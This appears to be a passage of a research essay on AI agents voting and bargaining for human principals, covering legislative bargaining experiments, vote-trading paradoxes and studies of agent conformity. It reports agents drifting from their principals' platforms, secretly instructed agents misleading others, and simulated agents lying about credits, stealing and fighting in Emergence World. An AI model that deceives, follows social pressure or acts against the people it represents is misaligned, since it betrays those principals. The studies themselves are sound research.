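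Discussion before the proposal affects majority and unanimous committees differently, according to Marina Agranov's survey, *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020). Under majority rule, members talk mostly in private. They tell the proposer how little they would accept, undercutting one another to avoid exclusion. In Baranski and Morton's data, proposers in groups of three asked for 61% when members could communicate, close to the prediction. Under unanimity, members talk mostly in public and about fairness, and reach more equal divisions. Talking also speeds up unanimous committees, which otherwise take longer to agree than majority ones.

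Agranov, Ali and colleagues asked whether people share because they care about fairness or because they find the bargaining hard to work out. Students at the University of California, Irvine, and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) bargained in groups of three under majority rule, in games of one, two or three rounds. In the one-round game, the proposer and one other member would each get 5% of the prize if the proposal failed, and the third member would get 90%. The proposer could easily see that the other 5% member would accept less, and could in theory keep 95%. In three-round games with a known next proposer, the first proposer could in theory keep everything, but had to reason through the later rounds to see how.

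The students shared much more equally in the longer games. At Irvine, equal splits, either among all three members or between two partners, made up 13% of accepted first offers in one-round games and 81% in three-round games with a known next proposer. At Caltech, the share rose from 22% to 52%. First proposers in Irvine's three-round games kept between 41% and 44% on average, regardless of how much the group knew about who would propose next. Theory predicted that they would keep 67% if nobody knew the next proposer and 100% if everybody did.

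A preference for fairness alone can't easily explain why the number of rounds made so much difference. Many Irvine students could not identify the weak partner even in two-round games, where nearly two thirds of offers to a single partner went to the stronger one. Voters also began to care about fairness in the longer games. Given how they voted, an equal split with a weak partner was close to the best offer a proposer could make.

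If people divide equally partly because the weak partner is hard to find, AI agents that can do the calculation easily might share less. The comparison between the universities fits this idea, since Caltech students have higher mathematics scores and proposers there kept more. But an agent also has to use the calculation when it chooses an offer, and some language models have failed to do so.

### Language models as proposers

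Fuad Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had language models play three representatives, each instructed to get the best payoff for its own constituency. One representative chose the final offer, and all three voted on it. If the offer failed, every constituency received a fallback payoff. Ali also recorded what the other representatives asked for before the final offer, because the votes alone wouldn't show whether a representative who blocked a deal had already suggested a better one.

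The first experiment compared majority rule with unanimity, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It included 12 conflict games, each with a menu of eight plans. Exactly one plan in each menu would leave all three constituencies better off than the fallback. The setter made an opening offer, the other two representatives made counteroffers, and the setter then made its final offer. Each game had two endings under each rule, giving 24 final votes per rule. In one ending, the representatives saw only which plans the others had named, and in the other they also saw the accompanying messages.

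| Result of the final vote | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, at one constituency's expense | 15 | 0 |
| Passed, with a gain for all three | 0 | 2 |
| Failed, leaving the fallback | 9 | 22 |

Majority rule often produced the kind of exclusion that Baron and Ferejohn's model predicts, and unanimity prevented it. Across these games and six others in which the constituencies' interests coincided, the worst-off constituency's payoff was about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale under unanimity than under majority rule.

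The veto blocked harmful plans, but every conflict menu also contained a compromise that all three constituencies would have preferred to the fallback. The 22 failures under unanimity and the nine under majority rule therefore left all three worse off than the compromise would have. Under unanimity, the other two representatives never proposed the compromise in their 24 counteroffers, and the setter put it to a final vote only twice.

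Ali then returned to the full-message versions of these negotiations and asked the setter for new final offers. In some of the new instructions, Ali listed how many constituencies would gain from each plan, repeated the number of votes needed, and told the setter to assume that representatives vote for gains and against losses. In the 12 unanimous conflict games, the setter proposed the compromise nine times with this help and once without it. No one voted on these offers, so the test shows only what the setter would propose.

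The next two experiments used binding votes that had to be unanimous and a different model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. Each game had four plans. One would give the proposer's constituency the most points but make another lose points, two would benefit all three constituencies, and the fourth was the fallback. Before the proposer made an offer, the representative of the constituency that stood to lose points publicly asked for one of the plans.

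In the final experiment, two copies of the proposer played each of 60 games. Both saw the same payoffs, request and reminder that the offer needed three yes votes, but only one saw how many constituencies would gain from each plan. The copy with this count reached an agreement that benefited everyone in 31 games, compared with 6 for the other copy, a difference of 41.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.8 to 58.5). It succeeded in 26 games where the other copy failed, and the reverse happened once.

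In all 60 games, the threatened representative asked for a plan that would help everyone. As instructed, the voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the threatened representative vetoed all 83 that would have harmed its constituency. Every missed agreement therefore resulted from the proposer's choice of offer.

One game from this experiment shows how a proposer can hurt its own constituency by asking for too much:

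| Points for | Fallback (P3) | Plan requested (P1) | Plan offered (P2) | Remaining plan (P4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's constituency | 41 | 51 | 77 | 57 |
| Requesting constituency | 42 | 58 | 33 | 47 |
| Third constituency | 42 | 60 | 71 | 50 |
| Constituencies better off than under the fallback | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The second representative asked for P1, which would have given every constituency at least 10 points more than the fallback. The proposer instead offered P2, which would have given the proposer's constituency 77 points but cut the second representative's constituency from 42 points to 33. The second representative therefore voted no, and everyone got the fallback.

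A setter like the one Romer and Rosenthal describe would first have ruled out any plan that could not pass. P2 needed the vote of a representative it would harm, which left P1 and P4. P4 gave the proposer's constituency more, so the setter would have offered P4 and received 57. The proposer instead offered P2, trying for 77, and got 41. Under majority rule, P2 would have been its best choice, because the third representative's vote would have been enough to pass it. The copy of the proposer that saw the counts also offered P2, even though the display showed that only two constituencies would gain and the instructions required three votes.

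Even with the improvement to 31 agreements, the proposer did only about as well as random choice. Two of the four plans in each game helped everyone, so a proposer that picked at random would offer one of them about half the time. Without the counts, the proposer had done much worse than that. It may have improved without predicting votes at all, since choosing any plan marked with a 3 would have been enough. Putting the threatened representative's request straight to a vote would have offered a mutual gain in all 60 games, although Ali did not test that rule.

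An earlier set of 60 Qwen games showed a larger increase, from 1 agreement to 37, but the copy that saw the counts also got an extra reminder of the three-vote threshold. The later experiment gave both copies the reminder, so it is better evidence of the effect of the counts.

Students who found a bargaining game hard to work out tended to offer equal splits. In Ali's games, the models tended to propose the plan that gave their own constituency the most, even when that plan could not pass. The games are too different for a direct comparison, but the results give little reason to expect that an agent with limited foresight will be fair by default.

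These results come from a single-author preprint and cover two models, neither among the strongest of late 2026. In each study, one model played all three roles, so the results don't show how agents built on different models would bargain. The menus were small, the payoffs were exact and public, and the proposer made only one final offer. The representatives had no platforms and were told only to get as many points as possible.

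Ali also designed later experiments in response to earlier results. He fixed the cases and the main comparison before running each of the two Qwen experiments, but he did not adjust for all the comparisons in the wider project. The evidence on majority rule and unanimity in conflict games comes from only 12 games with GPT-4.1, and Ali tested the counts with binding votes only on Qwen under unanimity.

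Stronger models may be better at working out which offers can pass. Under unanimity, that should lead to more agreements that benefit everyone, because any representative can veto an offer that would leave it worse off. Under majority rule, it could also make a proposer better at finding a partner who will settle for little and at excluding everyone else.

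## How can vote trading leave every agent worse off?

An agent that can't write the proposal can still bargain with its votes on everything else. It can support a bill it mildly dislikes in return for another agent's support on a bill it cares about more. This is called vote trading or logrolling, and it sometimes helps everyone.

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, represent three districts of a town, and each sponsors one bill. A bill gives its sponsor's district 5 points and takes 2 points in tax from each of the other two. If the agents vote according to their platforms, every bill fails by 2 to 1 and each district scores 0. But if A votes for B's bill, B for C's and C for A's, all three bills pass by 2 to 1. Each district then gains 5 points and loses 4, which leaves it 1 point better off than without the trade.

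Ordinary voting gives a mild objection the same weight as a strong wish. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1962 that vote trading corrects for this by letting voters express how much they care, as Miller recounts in *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting*.

The three-way deal works for everyone because it covers three bills. If agents value each bill separately, a swap that changes only two results can't help everyone under majority rule. The swap reverses two majority decisions, and any two majorities share at least one agent, who now gets the result they opposed on both bills.

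### Three profitable deals that add up to a loss

Now suppose the council holds three meetings and votes on two bills at each. The sponsors are A and B at the first meeting, A and C at the second, and B and C at the third. Agents can trade votes only within a meeting. Each bill is still worth 5 points to its sponsor's district, but it takes 3 points from each of the others. If the agents vote according to their platforms, all six bills fail and everyone scores 0.

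A and B can agree to vote for each other's bills. Each gains 5 points from its own bill and loses 3 from the other's, so each is 2 points ahead. C's district loses 6 points from the two bills. The other two pairs can make the same kind of deal.

| Deals made | A's score | B's score | C's score | Agents who prefer this to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| A with B | 2 | 2 | −6 | A and B |
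| A with B, A with C | 4 | −4 | −4 | A and C |
| All three | −2 | −2 | −2 | B and C |

Each agent gains 4 points from its own two deals and loses 6 from the deal between the other two. All three would rather return to the top row, so the table shows a majority cycle like the one over the hospital sites. Miller points out that in a council of three, any two agents who trade form a majority. In a larger council, a pair can change a result only if the vote is close enough.

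If C alone refuses to trade, A and B still make their deal, and C ends at −6 instead of −2. Each deal C makes adds 2 points to its score, whatever the others do. The voters in each district would therefore be right to let their agent trade, even though all three districts would be better off if no agent could.

These bills differ from the ones in the three-way deal only in their cost to other districts. If that cost is *c*, a deal gives each trader 5 − *c* and takes 2*c* from the outsider. After all three deals, every agent's score is 2(5 − *c*) − 2*c*, or 10 − 4*c*. When *c* is between 2.5 and 5, each pair gains from its own deal, but the three deals together leave everyone worse off.

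This is a simplified version of an example from Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*. In their example, all six bills pass when the three members vote according to their platforms, and each member ends up with 2 points. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, work through the swaps. Each swap defeats two bills, gives each trader 2 points and takes 6 from the member left out, so after three swaps everyone has 0.

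Riker and Brams thought occasional trading was probably good for society and blamed the paradox on systematic trading. But in the six-bill example, even one deal lowers the three districts' combined score by 2 points, so the effect of trading depends heavily on which bills the agents trade over. Riker and Brams hoped to explain real cases such as the American tariff. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider had argued in 1935 that Congress set out to protect a few deserving industries and ended up protecting so many that the policy no longer served its purpose.

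Someone checking the six-bill council for drift would find six votes that depart from the agents' platforms. They would need a record of the deals to see that each vote was part of a trade worth 2 points to the principals of the agent that cast it.

### Whether trading ever stops

A swap changes which bills will pass, which can give other agents a reason to trade, and so on. Riker and Brams suspected that trading might never settle unless it was limited. Casella and Palfrey (2018), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, proved that it can always settle.

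In their model, a vote is like a paper ballot for one issue, and an agent who receives it can use it or trade it again. Agents make a trade only if each of them would be better off were the council to vote immediately afterwards. From any starting point, some sequence of these trades leads to a stable position, where no group of agents has a profitable trade left. If only pairs may trade, and they exchange only votes that affect a result, trading stops regardless of the order of trades.

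The proof for pairs gives each agent a score for the ballots it holds, found by multiplying the number of ballots on each issue by how much the agent cares about that issue. In the six-bill example, an agent starts with two ballots worth 5 and four worth 3, for a score of 22. A deal exchanges a 3 for a 5, which raises the score to 24. The score can't exceed 66, the value of holding every ballot on all six bills, so the agent can't go on making such swaps forever. (Swaps on issues decided by more than one vote can lower a score, but these can happen only a limited number of times.)

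When larger groups can trade, some sequences of trades cycle. But if every profitable trade has some chance of being next, trading will eventually stop.

If only pairs can make deals, trading may end in a stable outcome that is worse for everyone, as in Riker and Brams' example. Casella and Palfrey show that this can't happen if the whole council can also make a deal together, because every member would agree to leave such an outcome.

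That protects the council as a whole but not each agent. Suppose the council drops the rule that trades must stay within a meeting. A and B can then support each other on all four of their bills, which gives them 4 points each and leaves C at −12. This outcome is stable because no further deal would help both members of any pair or all three agents. It doesn't leave all three worse off, but C's voters lose twice as much as they would from a single deal between A and B.

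Trading can also lead a group away from a result that would beat every alternative in a majority vote. In one of Casella and Palfrey's examples, five voters would reach such a result without trading, by passing three proposals. After three swaps, each benefiting both voters who made it, only one proposal passes. Three of the five voters prefer the original result, but no further trade that benefits both sides would restore it.

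### Trading among students

In *Trading Votes for Votes*, Casella and Palfrey (2017) tested the theory on 85 Columbia University students in committees of five. Each committee decided two or three issues per round. Every student could see how many points each member would earn from each decision, and was paid for their own points.

Each student started with one vote on each issue and could offer to swap a vote on one issue for a vote on another. When somebody accepted, the student who had made the offer saw how the swap would change the results and could still reject it. The market stayed open for two or three minutes, plus ten seconds for each completed swap. A computer then cast everyone's votes for the sides they preferred.

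Committees made an average of two or three swaps per round. By the end, no pair had a profitable swap left in 76% of two-issue rounds and 64% of three-issue rounds. But only 17% to 26% of swaps, depending on the game, gave both traders an immediate gain, and more than 40% left both traders' points unchanged. Students often collected extra votes on their most important issue even when these made no difference to the result. Casella and Palfrey suggest this may have been a precaution against later trades.

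Later trades could certainly undo earlier ones. In the two-issue game, one pair could profit by reversing both decisions, after which another pair could profit by reversing them again. The researchers compared the final result with the one that would have followed if voting had taken place just before each swap:

| Game | Swaps that left both traders better off in the end | Swaps that left the traders worse off in the end |
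|---|---|---|
| Two issues | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| Three issues, first version | 3.8% | 11.8% |
| Three issues, second version | 6.3% | 14.3% |

Across the three games, a swap was about twice as likely to hurt the traders as to help them. The final decisions usually matched those the committee would have made without trading. However, these games couldn't have shown trading raising the committee's total points, because the researchers had chosen points for which the result without trading already had the highest total. Every decision that trading reversed therefore lowered that total. The published version, also titled *Trading Votes for Votes* (Casella and Palfrey, 2021), again reports that trading moves towards stable positions, with less support for the theory's account of individual swaps.

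People may also hold back from the most harmful deals. In *Logrolling affects the relative performance of majority and unanimity rule*, Charroin and Vanberg found that laboratory subjects were less likely to make deals that imposed large losses on outsiders, or complicated deals involving many voters or proposals. They suggest that concern for others and limits on reasoning could both reduce the damage from vote trading. An AI agent instructed to consider only its own principals might lack that concern for others, and a capable one might not have those limits on reasoning.

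Casella and Macé reviewed the theory of vote trading and the experiments that tested it. They concluded that trading is typically inefficient and improves on ordinary voting only under restrictive assumptions.

### The Stanford class legislature

*Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a 2026 Stanford class in which Andrew Hall, Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew let thirty students' AI agents trade votes. The students had trained the agents the week before by discussing their own views with them. The agents then voted on the three shareholder proposals that had most divided the class in a survey.

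Each agent had 100 tokens, which it could offer other agents for their votes. It could also make public statements and see the running tally, the history of the session and the deals already on offer. When an agent accepted a deal, the software locked its vote, even if the agent later said it wanted to vote differently. The students could read their own agents' reasoning but not intervene.

Selling votes for tokens differs from swapping votes because the seller can save the tokens for later. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* sets out the case for such a market, which is that people who care more about a decision can buy influence over it and compensate those who care less. One agent used the market this way, selling its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spending the proceeds on the other two. The student said this was the part of the run that best matched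 his preferences. Nobody had told the agent to do it, and Hall and his colleagues acknowledge that it may have been a fluke.

Other agents traded less sensibly, many of them for votes that were already going their way. As Riker and Brams observed, a trade can benefit both sides immediately only if it changes a result. If a proposal leads by 18 to 12, its opponents must win over four supporters to defeat it outright. Trading for the vote of an agent that already opposes it doesn't bring them closer.

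These payments may have served some purpose, because the software enforced every deal, so paying an ally also stopped anyone else from buying its vote. The Columbia students, too, often acquired votes that changed nothing. But Hall and his colleagues saw no sign that the agents had a coherent plan, and suggest they may not have understood whose votes mattered.

One student complained that her agent voted against all her preferences without making a single deal. Another complained that her agent switched sides on the proposal she cared about most, with no clear justification. She wondered whether she had given it too little personality to withstand social pressure.

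This was a single classroom run, and the tokens were worth nothing outside it. Hall and his colleagues say the agents talked as if they cared about their balances but had no real stake in them. They think the number of proposals, the supply of tokens, the information in the prompts and the enforcement of deals all affected what happened, but they don't know which mattered most. They propose twenty more runs that vary these choices. They don't report whether any deal changed the result of a vote, so we can't tell from this run whether trading left the students better or worse off.

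### What an agent needs to know to trade faithfully

In the six-bill example, A's platform lists a yes on A's own two bills and a no on the other four. Those positions would be the same if each of the four bills took 6 points from A's district instead of 3, but a deal with B would then leave A's voters 1 point worse off instead of 2 points better off. An agent that knows only the yes and no positions therefore can't tell whether a trade would help or hurt its voters.

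Hall and his colleagues conclude that an agent must also know what its principal would fight for, what the principal would give up to win something more important, and which lines it must never cross. Almost none of the agents in the class had this information. A student who answered ten questions about shareholder proposals may never have said which proposal mattered most. The agents also predicted their students' votes only modestly better than chance, so some may have sold votes without knowing how their students would have voted.

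When a condition links two issues, as with the clinic and the tax rise, an agent can't judge a trade only by how much weight it gives each issue. Before it trades away its vote on the tax, it has to check the whole package that would result.

It should also consider who might trade next, since another pair may reverse the result it has just traded for. In the six-bill example, however, better forecasts wouldn't help, because each deal benefits the pair that makes it, whatever the others do. The agents there need permission to agree with the whole council that nobody will trade. An agent's mandate could, for instance, forbid it to trade unless another agent trades first. If all three agents published that rule and followed it, they would stay at 0. If A and B traded anyway at the first meeting, C could still trade at the other two and limit its loss to 2 points.

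## When does an AI agent depart from its own platform?

The councils described so far went wrong even though their agents followed their platforms or departed from them only to serve their principals. Real language-model agents are less dependable because they misread instructions, fill gaps with their own opinions and give in to other agents. Someone who sees only the final decision can't tell whether the agents departed from their platforms or whether faithful votes combined to produce a bad result.

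### Three tallies

To separate the two, one can apply the council's decision rule three times. The platform tally uses the positions written in the platforms. The solo tally uses the votes the agents cast alone, before any contact with each other. The final tally uses the votes they cast after interacting.

In the earlier clinic council example, building both the clinic and the tram requires a tax rise. Suppose the model behind Agent C leans towards balanced budgets, so C, voting alone, supports the tax rise that its platform rejects. In the debate that follows, B persuades A to drop the tram.

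| | Written platform | Vote cast alone | Vote after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| Agent B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Agent C | 010 | 011 | 011 |
| Majority | 110 | 111 | 101 |

The platform tally is 110, the unfunded package that all three agents ruled out. No agent has drifted yet, so aggregation alone explains this result. The change from 110 to 111 measures the effect of C's drift when voting alone, and the change from 111 to 101 measures the effect of the debate. Agents that kept to their platforms would have done worse than 101, because they would have left the town with two projects and no money to pay for them. Someone who knew only the platforms and the final 101 might still blame the agents for choosing a package that none of them ran on.

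Agents can depart from their platforms even when the tallies match. If B voted 010 and C voted 100, the council would still reach 110, but each agent would have departed from its platform on two of the three issues. One therefore also has to count the individual votes that changed. Each stage needs repeating too, because a language model's answers can vary from run to run. If the solo votes differ between runs, only a larger difference after the interaction is evidence that the interaction had an effect.

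Votes that an agent gives in trades its mandate permits don't count as drift.

### How agents vote alone

The Stanford class described in *Training AI to Govern for Us* tested how its agents voted individually a week before they traded votes. The students first voted on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that their answers would later be used to test their agents. Each student then trained an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and the software inserted what the student had said into the agent's instructions. On average, the agents matched their students' votes 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for coin flips.

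Two agents matched their students on all ten votes. One belonged to a student who noticed that her agent kept asking about topics she had already covered, and who demanded ten questions it expected her to find hard. The other belonged to a student who told his agent to challenge his answers, which turned the interview into a debate. If every agent had a 62% chance of matching each vote, the chance of two or more perfect scores among thirty agents would be about 1 in 40. So some agents probably did represent their students better than others, although those two students' views may simply have been easy to guess.

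A clear majority can almost disappear when each agent has only a 62% chance of voting as its principal would. Suppose thirty principals favor a proposal 18 to 12, and their agents' errors are independent. The expected vote is then 15.7 to 14.3, and the proposal wins outright only about 53% of the time.

However, these agents worked largely from interviews, which is harder than following a platform with a written yes or no on each issue. The 62% is therefore a better guide to how agents handle issues their platforms leave out than to how often they break a promise.

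*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) investigated where an agent gets its opinions when it goes beyond its platform, using four models and the profiles of 100 invented American voters. As a delegate, each model predicted how a voter would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it scored how well the voter would fare after a yes and after a no, both soon and many years later, and a formula picked the option with the higher weighted total. Each model also gave its own position with no voter in the prompt, which the paper calls its default.

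On policies that divide experts, Claude Sonnet's votes agreed with its default for 57% of voters when it acted as a delegate and for 72% when it acted as a trustee that gave most weight to the long term. For GPT-4o, agreement rose from 63% to 83%. The defaults tended to be liberal, so the switch from delegate to trustee mostly affected conservative voters. Across the models, agreement with the default rose from 19% to nearly 62% for Republican profiles and fell from 92% to 86% for Democratic ones.

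The trustee instructions also moved votes towards expert opinion on subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and water fluoridation. For Republican profiles, agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%. But every model's default already matched the experts, so the models may have judged well or just moved towards their defaults. Since the voters were fictional, nobody could check whether the delegates predicted them accurately or whether the trustees served their interests.

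If the three clinic agents were all trustees built on one model, they might all adopt that model's default and vote for a balanced budget. This would remove the inconsistency, but it would also remove the differences between the platforms, so it would hardly matter which agents the town had elected.

### How interaction changes votes

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) compared moral judgements that models made alone with those they made in groups. They gave six models dilemmas such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. Each model rated how acceptable the harmful act was from 1 to 7, both alone and in groups of two or three copies of itself that discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree.

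The groups accepted direct, personal harm more readily than the same models did alone. In these dilemmas, the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high in groups. Ratings of indirect harm, such as flipping a switch that kills one person to save many, did not change significantly. The effect varied widely between models. It was largest for Google's Gemma 3, and it appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 only in groups of three.

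Every member of a group was a copy of the same model, so combining their solo ratings would have given roughly the rating that one copy gives alone. The difference between group and solo ratings must therefore come from the discussion or from the instruction to reach a shared judgement. Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently because they pay more attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found different patterns in the models. Some gave less weight to moral rules in groups, and others became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. An agent whose platform contains an absolute promise might be vulnerable to the first change, although the agents in the study had no promises to keep.

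Agents can also change their votes without hearing an argument. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 50 agents that all ran on the same model. Each agent supported one of two opposing opinions. At every step, the software picked an agent at random, showed it which opinion each of the others supported and asked it to choose one. The agents had no memory, even of their own previous answers. The researchers tried this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

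Nearly all the results fitted one formula. Call the opinions A and B, and let *m* be the number of A's supporters minus the number of B's, divided by the size of the group. It runs from −1, when everyone supports B, to 1, when everyone supports A. The chance that an agent chooses A is

½[1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and *h* measures its own bias, which is positive if it favours A.

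Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A 69% of the time, so the group moves towards A. But if 45 of the 50 agents support B, *m* is −0.8 and an agent chooses A only about 8% of the time. The group then settles with about 47 agents on B, although each of them would probably choose A in an evenly divided group. Groups that start above the tipping point of about 36 B supporters tend to stay with B, and those that start below it tend to move to A.

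A group can get stuck in this way only if its agents follow the majority strongly and have a fairly weak bias. It can't get stuck if β is 1 or less, or if β is 2 and the bias exceeds about 0.27. De Marzo and colleagues estimated β and the bias for each model and pair of opinions. They calculated that groups could get stuck on the disfavoured opinion in more than 60% of pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a small Gemini model and about 30% with GPT-5-mini. They then tested 20 pairs per model by starting groups with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. The formula correctly separated the pairs where groups stayed there from the pairs where they recovered. For example, groups of Gemma agents that started on the side of fossil fuels always returned to renewable energy.

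A council could start on the wrong side of a tipping point because of a misleading early count, or because a few agents refuse to move. But elected agents should be harder to sway than the agents in these simulations, which knew only what the others supported. In the formula, a clear written position should act like a strong bias. The simulations didn't include agents with such positions, so they don't show how strong that bias would be.

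Interaction can even produce a preference the agents didn't start with. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studied a game in which randomly paired agents each chose one of two words, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five rounds. The researchers measured how likely each of four models was to choose either word in every possible state of memory, then used these probabilities to simulate 1,000 games for each of eleven word pairs in groups of 24.

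All four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her", and groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his". The models responded differently to earlier rounds, and repeated interaction magnified the difference. In other cases, the group reversed an initial preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

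Above a certain size, groups that reached agreement always settled on the same word, whatever happened in the first few rounds. This threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A test on a small council might therefore miss a bias that appears in a larger one.

Flint and colleagues rewarded agents for matching one another, which reasonably models agents that have to agree on a joint text, but an agent casting a secret ballot for its own voters doesn't have that reason to match anyone.

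### Why similar agents move together

A majority vote can correct many of the agents' mistakes if those mistakes are independent. Suppose all the platforms on a council support a clinic, but each agent has a 20% chance of voting against it by mistake. With three independent agents, the council rejects the clinic 10.4% of the time, and with nine, only about 2%. If the agents share a model and always make this mistake together, the council rejects the clinic 20% of the time, no matter how many agents it has.

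Real agents fall between these extremes, since even copies of one model receive different platforms and can give different answers. Using models from several companies should make the agents' mistakes less alike, but it won't remove a bias the models share. The four models that Fulay and colleagues tested came from two companies, and all four leaned liberal by default.

Similar training may also make agents more persuasive to one another. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent answer questions with known correct answers after reading the answers and reasons of five others. They secretly told some of the five to argue for a wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two misleading agents, but their accuracy collapsed when there were three. When all five were misleading, Gemma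 3 12B answered fewer than 10% of questions correctly.

In several tasks, misleading arguments from Qwen2.5 14B misled agents from the Qwen family more than GPT-4o's arguments did. Ko and colleagues suggest that agents find an argument more persuasive when its style is similar to their own, provided the model that wrote it is capable enough. If they are right, when four of a council's five agents are built on the same model, those four may influence each other more than their votes alone would suggest. However, the agents in the study were answering factual questions, not defending platforms.

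### Mixed groups in Emergence World

The studies by Keshmirian, De Marzo and Flint all used groups of identical models. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) compared single-model groups with a mixed one. They ran five simulated towns for up to 15 days, each with ten agents that could talk, trade, steal, fight and vote on proposals. A proposal needed 70% approval to pass. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used all four models. Every town had the same ten roles, such as conflict mediator and risk researcher, and the same rules against theft, violence and arson.

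The single-model towns ended very differently. All ten agents survived in the Claude town, where they committed no violence, theft or arson and cast 98% of their 332 votes in favour of proposals. All ten also survived in the Gemini town, despite constant violence. All the agents in the Grok town died within four days, and the GPT-5-mini agents died without ever voting. Three agents survived in the mixed town. Its residents voted more than those of any other town but agreed less, with approval close to 55%.

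The researchers also compared how often each model broke the rules in the two settings. The table gives punches, thefts and arson as a percentage of all actions.

| Model | Agents in the mixed town | Single-model town | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 0% | 0.04% |

The fall in Grok's rate is the most striking result, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained the Grok agents. But the single-model figure comes from ten agents in all ten roles over less than four days, while the mixed figure comes from three agents in three roles in a town that lasted 15 days. Comparing the same roles over the same days would be a fairer test.

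Claude's increase is much weaker evidence, because it consists of three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent, whose assigned role was to take risks that others avoided. *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a blog post by Emergence AI, the company that developed the simulation, draws much stronger conclusions from this, claiming that Claude agents adopted "coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in mixed groups and that a safe agent can learn unsafe behaviour from its peers.

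The Claude agents changed in the opposite direction on honesty. The researchers confirmed 18 cases of deception in the Claude agents' own town, mostly agents claiming to have run out of credits when the records showed they had some left. They confirmed 12 cases in the mixed town, none by a Claude agent. The mixed town had only two Claude agents, so this could easily be chance, but it is no weaker as evidence than the three violations.

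The company has an interest in these results because it built the platform, is looking for partners to use it, and argues that tests of single models are not enough. The paper is more careful than the blog post. It reports one representative run per town, says that repeated runs had broadly similar outcomes, and makes no statistical claims about which model is better. It notes that the researchers chose cheaper models instead of each company's best.

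No one elected these agents, either. They had roles instead of platforms, and their instructions sometimes conflicted. For example, they were told that punching and intimidating others were ways to gain influence, but also warned that violence was a crime. An agent that threw a punch broke a rule, but it had made no promise to voters against which to measure drift. The simulation gives some reason to test agents alongside the kinds of agents they will encounter in use, but it doesn't show that mixing models makes elected agents less faithful to their platforms.

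### Would better models solve the problem?

These experiments mostly reveal how unreliable current models are, so one could argue that collective decisions will match the platforms once the models improve. The Stanford agents ran on a small model and often failed to predict a single person's votes. The changes in the moral dilemmas and the word games came from how models behave in groups, and those experiments had no conflicting platforms to combine.

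A model can get better at following instructions and still give too much weight to other agents' views. De Marzo and colleagues report that more capable models tend to follow the majority more closely, and Ko and colleagues found that a model trained to reason step by step was about as easy to mislead as the others.

Improving the models cannot change the platform tally, which doesn't depend on a model. Even agents that follow their platforms perfectly could leave projects unfunded or overrule a majority of their voters. The order of votes, a sole proposer or permitted vote trading could also lead them to bad results.

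Other failures should become rarer, such as votes that change with the order of projects on a ballot.

None of these studies reports all three tallies, so they can't show how much of a group's divergence comes from drift and how much from aggregation. The Stanford class came closest, because its simulated legislature voted on three proposals from the original survey. The class therefore had the students' own answers and the agents' solo and final votes on the same proposals, but Hall and his colleagues don't report the totals side by side.

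Comparing agents' solo votes with their votes in the legislature would help explain why one agent voted against its student on all three proposals. If each solo vote had an independent 38% chance of being wrong, about 5% of agents, or one or two in a class of thirty, would get all three wrong before talking to anyone. The legislature may therefore have had nothing to do with this agent's failure.

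Even with full results, the class would be a poor place to look for aggregation effects. Three yes-or-no proposals allow only eight combinations of positions, and thirty students could easily have held most of them. The proposals also weren't linked by any condition that majority voting could violate.

A council of three language models with the clinic platforms would be a better test, and it would be easy to run many times with and without debate. Before the first run, the researchers would have to decide whether Agent B counts as faithful if it breaks its tax promise in order to keep the pledge that all three agents made.

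## Which decision rules keep results closer to the platforms, and at what cost?

A council's decisions would always match a platform if one agent made them all, but few people would consider that an improvement. A decision rule therefore needs a better aim than avoiding combinations of decisions that no platform contains.

### When divergence is a fault

A divergent result is a fault if it breaks a commitment that every agent made, or if every agent ranks another available decision above it. If it does neither, any change would leave at least one agent no better off, and the voters who dislike the result were merely on the losing side of some votes.

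By this test, the package 111 that came from the platforms 110, 101 and 011 was a fair compromise if the agents cared about the projects separately and equally. The expensive tram was a fault, because all three agents preferred the cheap one. The unfunded library was also a fault, although a pledge can stop serving its purpose. If a national grant had paid for both projects, the council would still have broken its pledge, but few voters would have minded.

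The test compares a result only with the agents' platforms, so it can't detect an agent like E, which kept its promise to build nothing even though most voters wanted every project.

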